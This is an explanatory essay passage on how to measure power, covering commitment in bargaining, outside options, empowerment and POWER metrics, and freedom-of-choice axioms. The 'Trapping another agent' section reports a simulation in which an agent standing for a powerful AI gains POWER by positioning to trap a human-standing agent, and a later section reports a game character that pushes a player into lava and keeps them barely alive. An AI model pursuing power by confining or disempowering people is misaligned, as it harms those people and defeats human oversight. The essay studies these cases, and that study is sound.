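Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If Red expects Blue to swerve, she should drive on and get 3 instead of 2. If she expects him to drive on, she should swerve and get 1 instead of −10. The same is true for Blue, so the payoffs alone don't determine who swerves.

Now suppose Red pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while Blue is watching. She can only drive on, while Blue can still swerve or drive on, so looking one step ahead, she has no empowerment and he has 1 bit. But Blue will get 1 if he swerves and −10 if he doesn't, so he swerves. Red gets 3, her best possible result, and Blue gets less than if both had swerved.

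This is commitment, which means deliberately removing one's own options, or attaching penalties to them, to fix what one will do. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The larger-set principle doesn't rule this out, because it holds only if the extra options don't prompt others to respond. Here, Red's ability to swerve gives Blue a reason to drive on.

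In Schelling's example, a seller knows that a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. If the seller then asks for $17,000, the house would cost the buyer $22,000, so he would refuse. The seller does best to accept $16,000, provided the house is worth less than that to him. Any forfeit above $4,000 would work, because the buyer could never gain more than that by paying over $16,000.

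An agent can gain from lacking an option even if she never chose to give it up. One could object that Red won because she had an extra option at the start, removing her wheel, and that a driver who can't remove hers has fewer options and may do worse. But Red would have done just as well if the wheel had come off by accident in front of Blue. Similarly, Schelling points out that a government too weak to collect taxes may receive aid that other countries would refuse if it could control its own resources.

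### When commitment works

Red's commitment works only if Blue sees that her wheel is gone and believes she has no spare. Otherwise, she has given up her only way to avoid a crash and gained nothing. Blue must also still be able to swerve, so commitment depends on the other party keeping an option. Schelling notes that a threat of mutual destruction is useless against someone who can't make his own side give way.

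The commitment must also be hard to undo. In the house example, the seller could offer a small sum to the third person to cancel the bet, and the third person would have reason to accept, since he wins nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Schelling suggests that the buyer could bet with many people, so that the seller would find it too expensive to deal with them all.

Finally, a party usually has to commit first. If the seller has already bound himself to take no less than $19,000, the buyer's bet prevents a sale that both wanted. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, where each letter binds its writer as soon as it is signed but takes time to arrive, so both may commit before either learns what the other has done.

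Suppose that in Chicken, two drivers who keep their steering wheels will both swerve, and there is a probability p that Blue is throwing his wheel away at this moment. Red's expected payoff is 3(1 − p) − 10p if she throws hers away and 2(1 − p) + p if she keeps it, so throwing it away is better only if p is below 1/12. If each driver reasons that the other will probably keep his or her wheel, both may throw theirs away and crash.

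Schelling found the same pattern in politics and business. Union officials may stir up their members before wage talks until the officials would lose their jobs if they accepted a low offer. American negotiators may be in a stronger position when Congress has fixed their terms by law and won't meet again in time to change them. These cases make the theory plausible but don't test how often it works, and Schelling admits that an observer can seldom tell whether people use the tactic deliberately. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he got the idea as a student from reviews of a book on game theory and then kept seeing it in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

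### An exit that nobody takes

Having more options can also help in a bargain, depending on the details. An outside option is what a party can get by leaving a bargain or relationship. Suppose a singer and a pianist can earn 100 by giving a concert together, if they agree on how to share the money. The singer could instead earn 20 by teaching that evening, while the pianist has no other work.

John Nash proposed in 1950 that two parties should choose the split that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get if talks broke down. If x is the singer's share, the product is (x − 20)(100 − x), which is largest when x is 60. She gets her 20 plus half of the remaining 80, and the pianist gets 40.

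Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared this rule with models in which two parties take turns making offers. In one model, each refusal risks ending the talks for good, perhaps because somebody else books the hall. The singer would lose less from this than the pianist, because she would still have her 20. When the risk is very small, the singer gets close to 60 and the pianist close to 40.

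In the other model, nothing interrupts the talks, but both parties dislike delay. If they are equally impatient and can reply quickly, they split the money almost equally. Suppose the singer can leave at any time to teach for 20. She could threaten to go, but the pianist has no reason to believe her because she can get about 50 by staying, so the split stays about equal. If teaching paid 60, she would leave unless he offered her at least 60, so he would offer 60 and keep 40.

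| What teaching pays the singer | Her share if talks may collapse by chance | Her share if she can only choose to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

The singer never teaches in these cases, since the two always reach a deal. Being able to teach still raises her share, but only if chance might force her to fall back on it or if she would choose it over a bad offer. Counting her options would miss this, because teaching adds one option whether it pays 20 or 60. Emerson's account also needs refining, because it implies that an alternative worth 20 should make the singer a little less dependent on the pianist. When she can leave only by choice, an alternative has no effect unless it is worth more than 50.

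Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the two ways of predicting a deal. The rule that exits matter only when someone would take them did well compared with the usual practice of treating an exit as the breakdown payoff. People who like fairness would also split the money equally when the exit is poor, so cases where the exit is worth more than half the money are more informative. The theory's prediction also depends on when a party can leave. In this model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer. Shaked found that if people can make an offer and leave as soon as the other side refuses, as they might on the telephone, the threat to leave may work.

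### Trapping another agent

In these bargains, each side wants money that the other would otherwise get. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, asked whether agents would conflict even if their goals were unrelated. They placed two simulated agents in a maze of 31 cells. Agent H, which stood for a human, first learned the best way to behave for each of many random reward functions while agent A moved at random. Harris and Suo then froze H's behaviour and trained A, which stood for a powerful AI, to do as well as possible against H. They calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions.

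H had less POWER when A had more options. With H in one cell and a discount factor of 0.1, H's POWER was 0.680 when A stood in a corridor and 0.653 when A stood at a junction. Across all positions, the two agents' POWER had a correlation of −0.54, so positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. Harris and Suo then repeated the calculation with a rule that the agents couldn't occupy the same cell.

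| Discount factor | Correlation if they can share a cell | Correlation if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The new rule reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, but it increased the conflict between far-sighted agents. A's POWER was highest when H was in a dead-end corridor and A was two steps from being able to shut H in. To trap H, A would have to stand at the mouth of the corridor, which would restrict A's own movements too. The advantage of being able to trap H appeared quite suddenly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

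The agents' goals were statistically unrelated, but each agent's reward depended on where the other stood, because it had a separate random reward for every pair of positions. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, then in the version where they could share cells, neither agent's POWER would have depended on the other's position, and the correlation would have been zero. The experiment therefore shows how conflict can arise between agents that affect each other's rewards, but not that any two agents with different goals will compete. H was also at a disadvantage because it had learned to deal with an agent that moved at random.

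An agent can also benefit from another agent's options. In an earlier test on a 3×3 grid, Harris and Suo gave both agents the same goals, and H had more POWER when A had more options. The correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5 when their goals were unrelated, and it rose to zero once their rewards had a correlation of about 0.2.

### Games with hostile and helpful characters

Chess programs gain by taking moves away from an opponent, but they do it to win. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, built a computer-game character that reduces a player's options without having any other goal of harming the player. It chooses actions by the formula

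0.5 × own empowerment − 0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.1 × transfer empowerment.

Transfer empowerment is the most information that the character's actions can carry into what the player senses. Suppose the warden at the junction always chooses exactly one of the three doors to unlock. He can't see where the traveller goes, so his own empowerment is zero. Hers is also zero, because she has only one way forward. But he has 1.58 bits of transfer empowerment, because he decides which of the three rooms she will see.

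In one test, the character and a player stood on a platform surrounded by lava, which took away one of a player's four health points each turn. At first the character stood in the player's way. When the researchers let it push, it shoved the player into the lava and blocked the way back. When they also let it heal the player, it still pushed them into the lava, but then healed them just enough to keep them alive, never enough for them to return to the platform. Controlling a living player added to the character's own empowerment, and when the researchers gave that less weight, the character let the player die.

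This behaviour depended partly on a rule the researchers had added, which made actions fail more often as health fell. With one health point out of four, an action worked only a quarter of the time. Without that rule, a character looking three steps ahead might not have treated injury as a loss of options.

In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton had earlier tried the opposite policy, raising the player's empowerment, with a companion character. When an enemy was about to shoot the player, the player's empowerment was highest if the companion confronted the enemy at close range or stepped into the line of fire.

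Both studies relied on watching a few scenes. A later master's thesis, *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, recorded 39,240 runs on 120 maps, with a computer program as the player. The hostile settings lowered the player's score compared with a character that acted at random, but the settings meant to be helpful didn't produce supportive behaviour. This may be because a player needs some options to reach any goal, so removing enough of them does harm, while extra options help only if they suit the player's goal. The robot that offered a person seven useless switches, for example, added options without helping.

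### Counting other people's responses

We can connect power over others with having options, which these cases seem to separate, by counting the outcomes an agent can bring about, including what other people will do in response. With her wheel, Red can guarantee herself at most 1, by swerving. Without it, she has fewer actions but gets 3 if Blue responds sensibly. Similarly, the warden never leaves the junction, but he can choose which room the traveller ends up in, so he can reach several futures if a state includes her position as well as his.

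This works well for an agent with a known goal facing people whose responses we can predict. If we average over goals, it is less clear whether commitment increases power, because without her wheel Red would be worse off under any goal that required turning. Responses can also be hard to predict. Before anyone commits, Chicken has two equally stable outcomes, one where only Blue swerves and one where only Red does. What Red can bring about depends on which outcome both drivers expect. Harris and Suo avoided this problem by fixing H's behaviour before they trained A.

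Counting outcomes also leaves out whether the other person is willing. A doctor whose patient gladly takes her advice and a kidnapper whose victim obeys out of fear may each be able to get someone to stay in bed for a week. Weber's and Emerson's definitions of power depend on whether the doctor or kidnapper could still do this if the other person resisted. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what the patient and the victim want and what would happen if they refused, and empowerment includes neither.

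Finally, Emerson observes that power over others often doesn't put people in a single order. An editor may be able to overrule a writer, the writer may be able to overrule a publisher who can't do without him, and the publisher can overrule the editor. Scoring each of them on how many futures they can reach can't reproduce this circle, because the editor would have to score higher than the writer, the writer higher than the publisher, and the publisher higher than the editor. We could score each pair of people separately, but we would then be measuring their relationships, as Emerson proposed, and no longer how many futures each person can reach.

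## How well do open options match ordinary ideas of power?

Parietti argues in *On the concept of power* that decades of debate in political science, sociology and philosophy haven't produced a proper definition of power. We can still compare measures of reachable futures with what most people would say about power in particular cases.

Open options match ordinary ideas of power in many cases. Someone who recovers from an illness or leaves prison can do more than before, and a dead person can do nothing. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Freedom and Animal Welfare*, mention that a high income or a lottery win leaves a person freer to pursue her interests. The match is weaker for rank, because a promotion can close off options as well as open them. A judge can send people to prison, but in many countries can't join a political party. Calling the judge more powerful than an ordinary citizen therefore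 requires a view about which options matter more.

Measures of reachable futures also explain why money and power don't always go together. The philosopher Peter Morriss, whose work Dowding discusses, thought it a fallacy to reduce power to resources. A millionaire on a desert island is as rich as she was at home, but she can reach fewer futures because she can't buy anything with her money.

### A prisoner and a king

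Suppose a prisoner can put his seven books on a shelf in any order, while a free woman with no books can settle in any of ten towns. He can reach 5,040 arrangements, which gives him 12.3 bits of empowerment, and her ten towns give her 3.3 bits. If every arrangement and every town has an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1, his POWER is over 0.999 and hers is 0.91. All these measures rank the prisoner as more powerful, but hardly anyone would agree.

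Most free people can arrange books too. If the woman owned the same seven books, she could have them in any order in any town, giving her 50,400 combinations. That may be why the problem seldom comes up in real life, but this solves it only when the free person has everything the prisoner has. A more general solution is to give every arrangement the same reward, as with the rooms that differed only in their wallpaper. His POWER then falls to 1/2, which seems right, but getting this result requires adding a judgement about what people want.

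Suppose a king has to sign every law that parliament passes, and ceremony fixes the rest of his day. His signature affects millions of people, but he has only one course of action open to him, so he has no empowerment. This seems right, because parliament makes the decisions. *power and luck* (2012) quotes Brian Barry's definition of power as a person's ability to "change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction he wants. If the king happens to like the laws he signs, he is lucky, but that doesn't make him powerful.

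The answer changes if only custom stops the king from refusing. He might then be able to block a law once, at the risk of losing his throne. This second option could give him influence even if he never used it, because parliament might avoid provoking him. So before we count the king's options, we need to know whether he is unable to refuse or would face serious consequences if he did.

### Why it is hard to avoid counting

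Economists have studied a similar problem under the name "freedom of choice". Like Kreps, they compare menus, but by how much freedom each offers. A steak lover may prefer a menu with only steak to one with monkfish, lamb, risotto and salad. But the steak menu gives her no choice, as Gekker and Piggins (2009) point out in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*. This work bears on power because, according to Dowding, capabilities (Amartya Sen's term for the real freedom people have to live in ways they value) can be reduced to individual power.

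Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for comparing menus:

- Any two menus with one item each offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- A menu with two items offers more freedom than either item alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change how they compare.

If the comparisons are also consistent, so that two menus that each tie with a third tie with each other, these axioms imply that only the number of items matters. For example, steak and fish tie with salad and soup. Steak alone ties with salad alone, so after we add fish to both, steak and fish tie with salad and fish. Fish alone ties with soup alone, so after we add salad to both, salad and fish tie with salad and soup. Steak and fish therefore tie with salad and soup. The same method shows that any two menus of equal length tie.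 A longer menu always beats a shorter one, because two items beat one by the second axiom, and by the third, the larger menu still wins after we add the same items to both.

Pattanaik and Xu called counting options "naive", although their own axioms led to it. But most people seem to count when asked about freedom. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries about two imaginary patients whose insurance plans let them choose among one to three hospitals, each rated for staff and comfort. A large majority judged the patients' freedom of choice by the number of hospitals. When participants judged which plan was better overall, they relied more on quality, though their methods varied a lot.

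When participants thought that one plan offered more freedom but no better hospital, they rated that plan higher overall 48% of the time, which suggests that many people value options beyond the best one. However, nobody asked them which patient had more power, and people who count three hospitals as options might not do the same for 5,040 ways to arrange a shelf.

### Two cars and a train

Pattanaik and Xu criticised their own result with a transport example. One traveller can take a train or a red car, and another can take a blue car or a red car. Under their result, having only a train gives as much freedom as having only a blue car, so adding a red car to each must leave the two equal. Yet the first traveller seems to have more freedom, because the second can choose only the colour of the car.

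One solution is to group similar options and count the groups, as Pattanaik and Xu suggested in 2000, so that the two cars count as one option. But this method ignores how different the groups are. Van Hees (2004) objects in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that, by this count, a choice between a blue train and a red bus offers as much freedom as a choice between a blue train and a glass of red wine.

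Other economists have measured how widely the options are spread. Marlies Ahlert and Rosenbaum each proposed a measure that, for options on a single scale, depends only on the two extremes. By either measure, a country that allows only far-left and far-right views has as much freedom of speech as one that also allows everything in between. Ahlert accepts this result, but van Hees finds it odd.

Van Hees tried to keep the method of adding items one at a time while giving more credit for unusual items. In his version, if two menus tie and we add the same item to both, the menu that differs more from the new item then ranks higher. If one menu already ranks higher, it continues to do so as long as the new item differs from it at least as much as from the other menu.

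This reasonable-sounding idea can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the options are holidays of one, two, three or four weeks, and we measure a new holiday's distance from a menu by the closest holiday already on it. A menu with only the one-week holiday ties with a menu with only the four-week holiday. Adding a three-week holiday to both puts the first menu ahead, because three is further from one than from four. Adding a two-week holiday then keeps the order the same, because it is one week away from the closest holiday on each menu. The menu with one, two and three weeks therefore beats the menu with two, three and four. But if we add the two-week holiday first and the three-week holiday second, the same reasoning reverses the result.

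Measuring the distance to the furthest holiday also leads to a contradiction. Van Hees mentions other theories of diversity that avoid the problem by starting from different assumptions. But all of these methods require someone to first judge how different two options are.

### Walking home and hopping home

Sen objected that counting options ignores what people want. Suppose he wants to walk home from the office. He has one option whether he may only walk or may only hop on one leg, but Sen thought it absurd to say that he has as much effective freedom when he may only hop. He also doubted that permission to hop would add anything for someone who can already walk.

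Judging a menu only by the item the person likes best ignores her other options. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. By this measure, she is as well placed when engineering is the only career open to her as when she can also choose others. But in the first case she would be like the king who happens to like the laws, because she would get what she wanted without having any say in it.

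Jones and Sugden tried to take account of what people want without relying on one person's tastes. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2004) explains that they count an option as significant if some reasonable person in the same position would prefer it to everything else on the menu. Adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant and otherwise leaves freedom unchanged. If no reasonable person cares about the order of seven books, the prisoner gains no freedom from being able to rearrange them.

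These two principles conflict with Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom, that all menus with one item offer equal freedom. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. The principles then imply that adding walking to a menu with only hopping increases freedom. By the axiom, hopping alone offers as much freedom as walking alone, so having both must also offer more freedom than walking alone. But the principles also imply that adding hopping to a menu with only walking leaves freedom unchanged.

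The axiom about single items is the easiest of these to give up if we are measuring power. Someone who can only walk home can do more of what people want than someone who can only hop. But once we give up that axiom, one excellent option can outrank several poor ones, and we are no longer measuring only how open a person's future is. We also need to decide which preferences are reasonable.

Foster describes a cautious rule under which one menu offers at least as much freedom as another only if it does at least as well under every preference the person might turn out to have. This leaves many menus unranked. If Jill might prefer either teaching or engineering, the rule doesn't rank a menu with only teaching against one with only engineering. In 1995 Kenneth Arrow gave each possible preference a probability and averaged the value of the best option under each. POWER works in much the same way,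 with reward functions in place of preferences.

Foster notes that Arrow's method can give the same ranking as counting options when every possible preference is equally likely. This helps explain why the prisoner's POWER was so high when each arrangement of books had its own random reward. We had treated every arrangement as equally likely to be somebody's favourite, which brought back the naive count.

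### Why a lottery player has no power to win

A person may be unable to use an option even if nothing is stopping her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of someone who rolls a six with a fair die. In one sense she was able to roll a six, because she did, but she didn't control the result. The philosopher Alfred Mele calls this a simple ability, and calls an ability that involves control an intentional ability. Power in the ordinary sense seems to require some control.

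Many philosophers have thought that a person has an ability if she would succeed if she tried. This view correctly implies that a lottery player lacks the ability to choose the winning numbers, since nothing stops her from choosing them but she would almost certainly fail if she tried. It works less well for a good golfer who misses an easy putt, since he tried and failed but presumably had the ability. Keith Lehrer described a man so horrified by red sweets that he can't bring himself to touch one. He would take one if he chose to, so the view counts him as able to, even though he can't make that choice.

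Jaster recently proposed judging an ability by how often a person succeeds across the relevant situations in which she intends to do something. A golfer would sink most easy putts, while someone playing a lottery by picking six numbers out of 49 would win about once in 14 million attempts.

People also need an opportunity to use their skills. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racket still knows how to serve, but she can't do it now. Morriss called the general skill ability and being able to use it in the actual circumstances ableness. Measures of reachable futures are closer to ableness, and their results depend on the time horizon, since a player who can't serve within a minute may be able to within a day.

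Reachability doesn't account for what an agent knows. Suppose a thief stands in front of a safe with a four-digit code. She can enter any of the 10,000 possible codes, one of which opens it, so an open safe is one step away. POWER assumes she acts as well as possible, which means entering the right code. The problem arises when the answer is already fixed but the agent doesn't know it. In a lottery drawn after she buys her ticket, no choice of numbers gives her more than a tiny chance of winning, and POWER already allows for chance.

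Turner and colleagues address this with a version of POWER based on what an agent would actually do. In their example with hidden endings, the agent can reach five endings from the start, but two of them each require one particular action out of 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The table shows the agent's POWER at the start, assuming that it is very patient and that each ending's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

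| What the agent knows | Endings it can choose among | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | None | 1/2 |
| How to reach every ending except the two hidden ones | 3 | 3/4 |
| How to reach every ending | 5 | 5/6 |

The agent's surroundings are the same in every row, so it gains power only by learning. This agrees with the saying that knowledge is power.

However, this version doesn't distinguish between what an agent can't do and what it won't do. Suppose a rich man is too lazy to pursue any goal. He would score as low as someone with no money, but most people would say that he has power and doesn't use it. We could assume that he tries as hard as he can, but if we assumed the same of the man who is horrified by red sweets, we would credit him with an ability he lacks. So we have to decide which mental obstacles reduce a person's power.

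### Options that last while a master permits

Suppose a servant may settle in any of ten towns as long as her master doesn't object, and he never does. A free woman can settle in the same ten towns. Both have 3.3 bits of empowerment and, with independent uniform rewards, a POWER of 0.91. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that the master dominates the servant, because he could interfere in her choices whenever he likes. Even if he never interferes, she has reason to flatter him and watch his moods.

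We can account for some of this by including what the master might do. If there is a 20% chance that he will restrict her to one town before she leaves, her POWER falls to 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.83. Counting whole courses of action also helps, because the free woman can insult the master today and leave tomorrow, while the servant may be able to do only one of these. But if the master is so easygoing that he would let her leave whatever she did, these differences disappear, even though Pettit would still say that he dominates her.

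To capture this, we could count only the options each woman would have no matter what the master wanted. The free woman would still have her ten towns, and the servant would have only the options he couldn't take away. But if we applied the same test to everyone else's wishes, almost nobody would have many options, because most of what people do depends on others. *Ranking Sets of Objects* gives the example of two people who trade with each other, where each can count only on the goods she already owns because any exchange needs the other's consent.

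A shopper also needs somebody's consent, but she can try another shop if one refuses to serve her, while the servant has only one master to ask. This suggests measuring how secure a person's options are by how many people would have to turn against her before she lost them. Similarly, in Emerson's account of dependence, a person depends less on someone else when she can more easily get what she wants elsewhere.

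Being free of a master doesn't always bring security. Browning and Veit point out that wild animals have to stay where they can find food, and that predators and rival animals restrict them further. A zoo animal's options depend on its keepers, but its food supply may be much more reliable than a wild animal's.

### Why an option is missing

Two people can have the same options for very different reasons. *Ranking Sets of Objects* gives the example of a man who can't become a footballer. In one case he has a physical handicap, and in the other the state bars black people from playing. The same careers are open to him in both cases. But in the second case the state has used power over him, and many people would say he has lost more freedom.

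The way someone makes a choice can matter too. Foster imagines that Jill becomes a teacher because society has ruled out engineering for women, because a village chief has pressured her, or because an official has chosen for her. Ruling out engineering shortens her list of options. The chief's pressure may change what she wants but not the list, so a measure based only on the list would miss it. If the official chooses for her, the careers on the list aren't really her options.

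| Ordinary judgement | Do measures of reachable futures agree? |
|---|---|
| Health, usable money and release from prison increase a person's power | Yes |
| Death ends a person's power | Yes, if we count only what she could still do |
| A king who can only sign has no power of his own | Yes |
| A prisoner gains little power from arranging books | Only if we add what people value |
| A thief who doesn't know the code can't open the safe | Only if we add what she knows |
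| A servant has less power than a free woman with the same choices | Only if we add how secure the choices are |
| A ruler has power over people who must obey | Only if we count what other people will do in response |
| A legal ban differs from a physical handicap | No, if both leave the same options |
| Pressure that changes what someone wants reduces her power | No, if her options stay the same |
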